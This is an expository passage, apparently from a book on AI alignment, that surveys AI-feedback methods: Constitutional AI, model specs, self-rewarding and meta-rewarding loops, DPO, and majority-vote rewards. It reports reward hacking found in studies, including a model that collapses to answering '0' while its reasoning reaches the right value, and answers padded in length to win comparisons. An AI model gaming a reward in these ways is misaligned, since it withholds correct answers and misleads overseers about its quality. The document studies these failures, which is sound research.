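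In the other case, the researchers dropped the reward model and had the small model rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the model gave 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the average was 7.5 before rescaling. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Evaluators still preferred the result 66 percent of the time, so the improvement cannot have come from a stronger model.

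### When a stronger critic does the teaching

Much of the work on AI feedback has used a judge far more capable than the model in training, which makes it hard to tell whether improvements come from the feedback method or from the judge's greater ability. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. At the time, developers of open models commonly fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The study applied this recipe to several base models, fine-tuning each on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts and using the other 90 percent to generate pairs of answers for GPT-4 to compare.

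Feedback from GPT-4 could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But models fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4, without the feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers used for fine-tuning before the feedback stage, its feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude wrote the answers and gave the feedback. The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model gave the feedback and judged the final comparison, using the same prompt.

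Part of the explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible answers, with a teacher whose answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and a student whose answers centred on the 40th. The student improved when it learned from rankings of its own answers, but it improved more by copying the teacher, because its own answers were rarely as good as the teacher's.

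They also trained each of two base models on the other's data. Mistral 7B won 71.1 percent of comparisons after training on preferences between its own answers and 68.5 percent after training on preferences between Llama 7B's answers. Llama won 45.0 percent with its own and 47.6 percent with Mistral's. The result depended mostly on which base model was trained, which is consistent with the view that light training brings out abilities the model already has.

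The study weakens many published claims for AI feedback, but it does not explain Lee and colleagues' result when the judge and policy were the same model. It also tested only how well models follow instructions. Imitation would have been useless to Bai and colleagues for reducing harm, because the helpful model's first answer to the wifi request was the one they wanted to get rid of. The company with the most capable model also has no better critic to use, so it has to rely on whatever its own model can recognise but does not reliably produce.

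### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model can teach itself only if it judges better than it writes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured whether models do, and whether they can explain the flaws they recognise. The team fine-tuned each model to summarise one aspect of a text, say whether a summary contained a flaw, and write a critique that named one. One critique pointed out that a story apparently set in a medieval kingdom took place in a video game.

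To put these abilities on one scale, they had the model write two summaries and chose between them in different ways:

- for generation, they took either one, which gives the model's ordinary quality;
- for discrimination, they took the one that the model rated less likely to be flawed;
- for critique, they took the one whose critique a person found less serious, counting an invalid critique as no problem at all.

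Suppose these choices produce a flawless summary 30, 36 and 33 percent of the time. The model then gains 6 points from what it can tell apart but only 3 from what it can put into words, and the other 3 points are the discrimination–critique gap. (These numbers are invented.)

Discrimination beat plain generation on every task that the models could do at all, which supports training models on their own judgments. For summaries, discrimination also beat critique, by about the same margin from the smallest model to the largest. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination beat critique on logic puzzles, but critiques were more useful than verdicts on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models probably have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques.

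Some of that knowledge may not be about the flaw. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and guess from it that the summary is poor. Such a verdict would be right more often than chance, but no honest critique could support it. The measurement also favours critiques somewhat, because a person removes the invalid ones while nobody corrects the model's verdicts. The models date from 2022 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in current models.

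In Constitutional AI, steps 2 and 3 depend on what the model can put into words, and step 6 depends on how well it can tell better answers from worse ones. When a model can recognize more than it can put into words, comparisons pass on more of its knowledge than critiques do, but a developer who reads the critiques to learn why one answer won will miss some of the reasons. Having the model write out its reasoning before a comparison helped Lee and colleagues' AI labeller only slightly, raising its agreement with people from 76.1 to 77.5 percent on summaries. Critiques also help human readers, and Saunders's labellers found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries with them than without.

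### Constitutions and specifications in 2026

The principles Bai and colleagues chose for their experiment were each a sentence or two long. Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, is 84 pages long. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its primary audience is Claude, Anthropic's model. The constitution gives reasons for its values. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why their developers want a behaviour in order to judge unfamiliar situations well. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

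Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. These uses correspond to the two halves of the 2022 procedure. The model evidently learns much of the wording, though this doesn't prove that it follows the text. Before the constitution was published, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and according to Willison (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of training.

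OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as written mainly for people, so that employees, users and the public can debate how models should behave. OpenAI trains models toward the Spec and tests them against it, but deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the document. One technique the article mentions is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written policies before answering. OpenAI says this helps but is not a complete solution.

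Much of the Spec covers conflicts between instructions. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever a user or developer asks, but their requests can override defaults. For example, the Spec discourages abusive language, but a user who asks for a comic roast should normally get one.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection covers what conversations and memories reveal about someone's wishes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

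OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), comes close to distinguishing approval from intent. It criticises a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current models do not fully behave this way yet, and OpenAI is exploring new training methods to get them there.

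Companies now use written criteria to judge much more than whether an answer is harmful. Lambert describes how the use of models to judge answers spread from preference labels to evaluation, and then to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

### What a principle settles

Suppose a judge compares the bill-splitting function that loses a cent with a correct version, under the principle "Choose the program that does what the user intended." The principle rules out deciding by tidy comments or a confident explanation, but it doesn't help the judge notice the missing cent. A judge that checks only two round sums, as the hurried reviewer did, will rate the programs equal and perhaps prefer the better-looking one. The label will then record the judge's approval rather than whether the program does what the user intended.

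A judge that notices the one-cent error still has to decide whether it matters. Friends splitting a restaurant bill may not care, but an accountant would. The answer depends on facts about the user that may not be in the prompt, and a longer constitution can't supply them. More capable judges should be better at spotting the error, but OpenAI argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-off between values is right. That is one of its reasons for publishing its choices.

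When Lee and colleagues replaced a bare request for the better response with detailed rating instructions, the labeller's agreement with people rose by 1.3 points for summaries and 0.7 for harmlessness, and fell by 0.2 for helpfulness. The labeller apparently relied mainly on the sense of "better" it had already learned. This helps when that sense is right, but an unusual principle may have less effect than its author expects. Labels from ICM with a constitution in the prompt would have the same weakness.

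### Checking how the model reads it

As with coherent labels, the test cases have to distinguish the intended reading from other likely readings. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one begins by asking the user to consider the ethics. A model that had reduced the whole Spec to "be cautious" would choose the unacceptable answer.

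OpenAI has turned the idea into a test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The suite is meant to cover as many statements in OpenAI's Model Spec as possible with a few examples each, partly to check whether models interpret them as the company intended. Newer models score better. OpenAI considers most of the improvement real, but notes that older models are tested against policies written after their training.

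Easy cases are of little use for this purpose. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the October Spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do in a hard case. Such examples would also make a poor test, because a model that misread the principles would still pass.

To test how the judge applies the wifi principle, a developer could write pairs of requests that share most of their words but need opposite treatment, such as one from a user who wants to get into a neighbour's network and one from a user who has forgotten the password to their own router. For each request, the judge compares a refusal with clear instructions. If it prefers the refusal both times, it is probably treating any mention of breaking into wifi as harmful. Showing each pair of answers in both orders would distinguish a real preference from a tendency to choose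 the first answer. If the judge is using the principle, replacing it with one about clarity should also change many of its choices.

When the judge's verdict differs from the one the principle's author expected, the principle may be at fault. OpenAI wants its rules to be definite enough that if one person writes an answer meant to follow or break them, another can tell which. A developer can test a principle's clarity by giving it, along with 50 difficult pairs of answers, to several people who didn't help write it. If they disagree, the principle needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge has misinterpreted the principle, and examples of the intended reading may help.

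Even if a judge handles the paired requests correctly, the policy trained on its judgments can learn something other than the written principles. OpenAI warns that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The developer therefore has to test the trained policy on paired requests too, including some on subjects absent from the training prompts. For example, an assistant that learned to refuse every request about wifi would look safe on harmful requests but would also refuse to help someone who forgot their own password.

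## Running a loop in which the model scores its own answers

In Constitutional AI, a fixed judge model compares answers and the policy trains on its judgments, so the policy can't learn distinctions that the judge doesn't make. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate judge. One network writes the answers, scores them and trains on the result, so every update also changes the judge. Because a request to judge an answer is itself an instruction, the researchers hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at judging, and so produce better training data for the next round.

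### One prompt through a round

Their version, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, starts from seed data and then repeats steps 2 to 5.

1. Fine-tune the base model on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a request, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5.
2. Produce new prompts by showing a model eight existing ones and asking for another.
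3. Have the model in training write four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model score each answer three times, and average the scores. The judging prompt awards up to five points, for relevance, for covering much of the question, for answering its basic elements usefully, for being clear and well organised, and for expert knowledge.
5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discard the pair if they tie, and train on the pairs that remain.

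Suppose the prompt asks for a function that splits a bill among any number of people, and the model writes these four answers. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: a correct function with no explanation | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| B: a function that loses a cent, with neat comments and a confident explanation | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: a function that works only for two people | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
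| D: general advice about splitting bills, with no code | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |

B, a nearly right program, becomes the winner, and D, which contains no program, becomes the loser. This ranking is correct, but training on it still makes the policy more likely to write the faulty program, because the correct function never enters the training data. A judge can therefore rank most pairs correctly and still train the policy toward a wrong answer, if it ranks that answer first.

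### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high average reward r without moving far from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. If β is the price of moving away, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

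π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The usual formula for preferences, σ(r(A) − r(B)), needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The remaining terms are probabilities that the two models already supply, which leads to the DPO loss:

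L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

- x is the prompt, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer.
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
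- σ is the same function as in the preference formula above, and E is the average over all the pairs.

In the example, y_w is B and y_l is D. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes B 1,000 times more probable and D 1,000 times less probable. These factors are less extreme than they sound, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (6.9 + 6.9) = 1.38, and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair's influence on the weights also shrinks as the model learns it, from 0.5 to 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

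The loss uses only the order of the two scores. A pair of answers scored 4.67 and 1.33 has the same effect as a pair scored 4.67 and 4.33, so the judge's small and doubtful preferences count as much as its clear ones.

### What two rounds did for Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first was the fine-tuning on seed data. The model trained on its own scores only twice.

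| Measure | After seed data | After one round of self-scoring | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other conversation, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
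| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 prompts. The final model scored 20.4 percent, ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, which was a strong result in early 2024. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and they too preferred the later versions.

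But the answers more than doubled in length, and the win rate did not correct for the tendency of human and AI judges to favour long answers. The model improved little on conversational maths questions and got slightly worse on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that their seed prompts contained little reasoning.

The judge also improved less than the overall figures suggest. A model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time. Adding the judging examples raised this by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-scoring added 3.0 more. Among answers to which the judge gave a perfect 5, the share that people had ranked highest was 41.5 percent before self-scoring and 43.2 percent after two rounds. Picking answers at random would have given about 35 percent. The judge showed the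 same weakness in the bill-splitting example, and the loop trains on these top-scoring answers.

### The human judgment in the seed data

The loop started with human judgment. People wrote the 3,200 answers, and the researchers kept only those that other people had ranked highest. A fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores for the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those that put the answers in the same order as human rankings.

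The researchers also chose the judging prompt by comparing it with alternatives. The same model agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time with the chosen prompt, but only 26.6 percent with a different five-point prompt, so a person's choice of wording affected agreement far more than two rounds of training did.

The experiment also relied on other models. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts in the main experiment, though a smaller test showed that the model in training could write them. The researchers used Claude 2 to compare successive versions during training so that they could decide when to stop. The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand human examples can improve a model more than their number suggests, but it does not show that a base model can supply the standard for judging answers without outside help.

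### Training the judge on judgments of its judgments

Self-scoring trains the model to answer and improves its judging only as a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave the same model another role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of one answer and picks the one that applies the scoring rules better. For the bill-splitting function, one judgment might give B a 5 for its explanation, while another gives it a 3 because of the missing cent. If the meta-judge prefers the second judgment, the pair is used to train the model to judge more like that.

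They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on Yuan's human-ranked judging data. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, they picked the answer whose 11 scores varied most. They showed the meta-judge pairs of judgments of that answer, in both orders, and converted its choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The best and worst judgments formed a DPO pair.

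They also controlled length by choosing the shortest of the answers with scores close to the top as the winner, and the longest of those close to the bottom as the loser. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters.

After four rounds, the model's AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for answer length, had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. The same loop with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score rose from 20.6 to 29.1 percent with the meta-judge and to 27.3 percent without it.

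Evidence that the judge got better is mixed. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 ranked consistently, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent without the meta-judge. When each judge chose its own best and worst answers, the figures were 64.5 and 64.4 percent. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They report that the meta-judge's tendency to favour judgments based on their position hindered further improvement in the third. By the second round, the meta-judge had also come to almost always prefer the judgment that gave the higher score. A model that checks its own judgments can repeat the errors it is meant to catch. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists such shared biases among the approach's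 main unsolved problems, along with cost and sensitivity to the prompt.

### Scoring one step at a time

A single score for a long solution gives little information about where the solution went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of mathematics. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

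In this loop, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares every pair. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step, and the best and worst candidates become a DPO pair, with the problem and all the earlier steps as the prompt. If all six tie, the search goes back a step.

| Model and method | Average accuracy after seeding | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
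| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, whole-solution scores | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, step comparisons | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, whole-solution scores | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, step comparisons | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These averages weight six benchmarks equally, though two are very small. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain from step comparisons came from those two, competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, on which it solved eight more problems in total. It gained 1.0 point on MATH and 1.1 on GSM8K, which are much larger. The 7B model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH is better evidence.

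The model learned to judge steps almost entirely from the seed data, which drew on human labels and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public collection of human verdicts on individual steps, used it to find better and worse steps, and had o1 write explanations. They kept about 4,200 examples on which o1 and the reward model agreed. After fine-tuning on these, the 7B model's judging accuracy on similar examples was 92.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for the base model with three examples in its prompt. Three rounds of self-reward then improved the policy but left its judging accuracy about the same, at 92.2 percent.

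### Making two internal rewards agree

A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward in addition to the scores it writes. The formula above gives this reward as β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much training has raised the probability of an answer. If training has improved the model's judgment of answers, the implicit reward and the written scores should rank answers the same way.

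Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that a model's judgments of its own answers often disagree with the implicit reward it learns through DPO. In Mistral 7B, after ordinary self-reward, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on. DPO pushes the implicit reward toward the labels it receives, so this suggests that the updated judge often rejected labels the previous version had given.

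The proposed fix adds a consistency loss, which pulls the two predictions toward each other whenever one of them is confident and rewards confident predictions so that both can't settle at 0.5. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the two predictions agree. The method resembles CCS, which also rewards consistency and confidence, but here the consistency is between two ways of reading a preference from one model. The researchers also averaged over several judging prompts and penalised length in some rounds.

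With the repair, Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 percent after three rounds. With ordinary self-reward it went from 10.65 to 10.74 percent, and with a strong external reward model it reached 15.9 percent. Removing either main part of the repair in the last round lowered the win rate by 2 to 3 points.

On RewardBench, Mistral 7B's written judgments in the ordinary loop were right only about half the time, and preferences on which the two rewards agreed were more accurate than those from either reward alone. Requiring agreement therefore filters out some errors, but not those that both rewards share, such as a bias toward long answers. This may be why a separate length penalty still helped.

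The same study shows how easily self-reward can look successful. With ordinary self-reward, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B raised its plain win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues call this a false improvement. Longer answers may also have inflated the plain win rates for Llama 2 70B, although the blind human comparisons make it unlikely that length explains the whole gain.

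### Whether the gains continue

One reason gains fade is that the loss raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and if the winner and loser are nearly the same, these two changes cancel out. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between winners and losers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

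They kept the gap between winners and losers from closing by taking losers from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and took winners from it whenever its best answer scored higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this reached a win rate of 29.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7 percent for four ordinary rounds using about the same computation. The current model still does the scoring, however, so the stronger training signal is not necessarily more accurate.

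Results from 2026 suggest that loops can run for longer than two or three rounds, usually with diminishing returns. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains a model on open-ended tasks set by a challenger trained alongside it, ran for six rounds with Qwen3-8B. The average score rose from 37.7 to 44.8, but the gain per round fell from 2.0 to 0.4 points, and 5.4 of the 7.1 points came in the first three rounds. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that gains level off below what training with reliable external labels achieves.

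The longest run of improvement among these studies comes from a method that stops the judge from learning from its own scores. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a challenger to write tasks on which a solver scores badly, a solver to score well on them, and a judge to keep up with both. The judge learns from pairs whose order follows from how the answers came about:

- The solver's answer beats the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
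- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks beats one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The method improved through at least ten rounds, while two comparison methods got worse after two. But the judge was a separate reward model that its developers had already trained on preferences, so the method didn't rely only on the model's own judgments. Chu and colleagues avoided pairs labelled by the judge because such pairs could reinforce its biases. Their own rules also have exceptions, since a long answer assembled from parts may be more complete without being what the user wanted, and the judge would still learn to prefer it.

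A decline after many updates does not prove that self-scoring was the cause. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with a reward from an external program that checked its code. In one long run, the success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 updates, then fell close to zero by update 200. The success rate also rose and then fell in shorter runs from several random starting points. A fair test of self-scoring therefore needs a comparison run that uses the same training method with an external reward.

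### What the 2026 guarantee guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, present what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-reward. The reward in their theory is not a written score from a judge. It is the log-probability of the answer under the current policy:

r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

Putting this reward into Rafailov's formula for the best policy, with π_t as the reference, gives

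π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results, so probable answers become more probable. This effect is called sharpening. Suppose β is 1 and the policy gives the function that loses a cent a probability of 60 percent and the correct one 40 percent. The faulty function's probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

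The main theorem covers T rounds with n pairs of answers in each. With high probability,

P[π_T(y*|x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

Here y* is the final policy's most probable answer to prompt x. The left side is the share of prompts on which the policy gives that answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. The number κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the initial policy's most probable answer, so it is large when the initial policy has low confidence in its answers. The number c is the lowest probability of the most probable answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable answer and the second most probable. The symbol ≲ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the policies training can reach include the ideal result of each update.

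The inequality means that, with enough data, the policy becomes confident in the answers it rates highest. It has no term for whether those answers are correct, so a policy that gives the faulty function 96 percent probability does as well on this measure as one that gives the correct function 96 percent. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

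They also conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, because the term with κ₀ shrinks as T grows. But c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting point, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. The term with κ₀ is therefore at most as large as the 1/√c beside it, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound.

The bound is very weak for long answers. If a model's top answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and n would have to be around a billion before the bound ruled anything out.

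The theorem's setting is even less like the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, because their judge reads an answer and can give it a low score even if the policy assigns it a high probability. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters in practice, since their implicit reward, which also comes from probabilities, disagreed with the written scores about half the time. A guarantee for written scores would need an assumption about how often the judge scores the better answer higher, including among the top-scoring answers that the loop trains on. A guarantee about the user's intent would also need to assume that "better" in the judging prompt means what the user wanted.

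## Rewarding agreement or confidence without a judge

A model that scores its own answers needs a judging prompt, which introduces a person's idea of a good answer. For questions with a short final answer, a majority vote among the model's own samples is a simpler signal. It relies on the assumption that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. A majority vote only compares answers to one question, whereas a search for coherent labels regularises across different questions.

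### One round of voting

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, as follows:

1. Pick 16 problems and have the current model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and count how often each answer occurs, ignoring solutions without a recognisable answer.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 if it does not.
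4. Update the weights by reinforcement learning, so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
5. Repeat with new problems. The updated model now casts the votes.

If 20 of the 32 solutions end in 18 and the other 12 end in 24, the average reward is 0.625. The solutions ending in 18 are 0.375 above average, and those ending in 24 are 0.625 below it. If all 32 agree, every solution gets the average reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

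Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement. A common version rewards low entropy:

r = −(1/n) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t. H is the entropy of that distribution, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far each distribution is from giving every token the same probability. Another multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. These rewards don't require a final answer that a program can extract, so a developer could apply them to an essay as easily as to an arithmetic problem.

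### What the reward does to a wrong majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the effect of voting from Rafailov's formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent. With β = 1, the vote multiplies the wrong answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, and leaves the other unchanged before rescaling:

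(0.60 × 2.72) / (0.60 × 2.72 + 0.40) = 0.80

The right answer falls to 0.20 after the first round and 0.08 after the second, by which point the wrong answer has risen to 0.92. If the right answer had started at 0.60, the same calculation would have raised it to 0.80 and then 0.92.

A real update covers only part of this distance, but He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. This process, called sharpening, can improve a model considerably. For example, if a model's individual answers are right 50 percent of the time but its majority answer is right on 65 percent of questions, sharpening can raise its accuracy from 50 toward 65 percent. The gain depends on the model initially being more confident in answers that are correct. Where it is confidently wrong, sharpening makes the wrong answer more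 probable.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on each of three problem sets and tested it on recent competition problems outside those sets. In all three cases, accuracy peaked at about twice the original model's. The peak essentially matched that of training on the true answers when the training set was 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark or 919 from past rounds of the AIME competition.

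The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after some 400 to 600 updates, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. Training on MATH also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

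They found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One is to stop early, and 1 percent of DAPO with true answers was enough to find a good stopping point. Another is to collect the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed, which stabilised training at a similar level of performance. The last is to train only on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities, which delayed the collapse and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with true answers.

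*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates, and by update 846 it was answering "0" regardless of the question. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. These solutions earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

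The model could still work out the right answers, but the vote counted only the last line of its output. Training had taught the model not to give them, which is the opposite of elicitation.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned ten months earlier that a majority vote would reward a model for answering "0" to every mathematics problem. They proposed a reward that also depends on the reasoning, favouring solutions whose intermediate steps make their own final answer more probable than the answers from other samples. With this reward, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2 percent on MATH problems, compared with 51.8 percent for a standard method that used the true answers. The sucrose solution should score badly under such a reward as long as some other sample still answers 68.4, but once every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare it with.

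Confidence rewards fail in other ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the product of token probabilities, the model's answers became too short, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly, but even after extensive tuning, the most stable voting run collapsed at around 1,000 updates. Self-certainty did worse in the April study, collapsing in every setting.

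### Which models and training sets are suitable

The number of training questions can affect whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 updates. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The policy also moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. The team suggests that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat's team similarly suggests that votes on a small set soon become unanimous and then stop changing the weights.

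Voting is therefore fairly safe on small training sets. A developer can train a model on the same questions it has to answer, without knowing the answers. Doing this on 40 competition problems improved accuracy without a collapse, and the model also got better at problems from another competition. Accuracy on other problems also improved when the researchers deliberately chose 32 training problems on which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong.

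The choice of model matters too. In the April study, only the models specialised in mathematics improved steadily with voting. The others tended to reach high rewards quickly, often through reasoning that did not support their final answers. The researchers made voting work for Llama 3.2 3B by first fine-tuning its base version on 43,500 problems with worked solutions, and it worked better when they also pretrained the model further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But they kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the later training without labels depended on earlier training that used labels.

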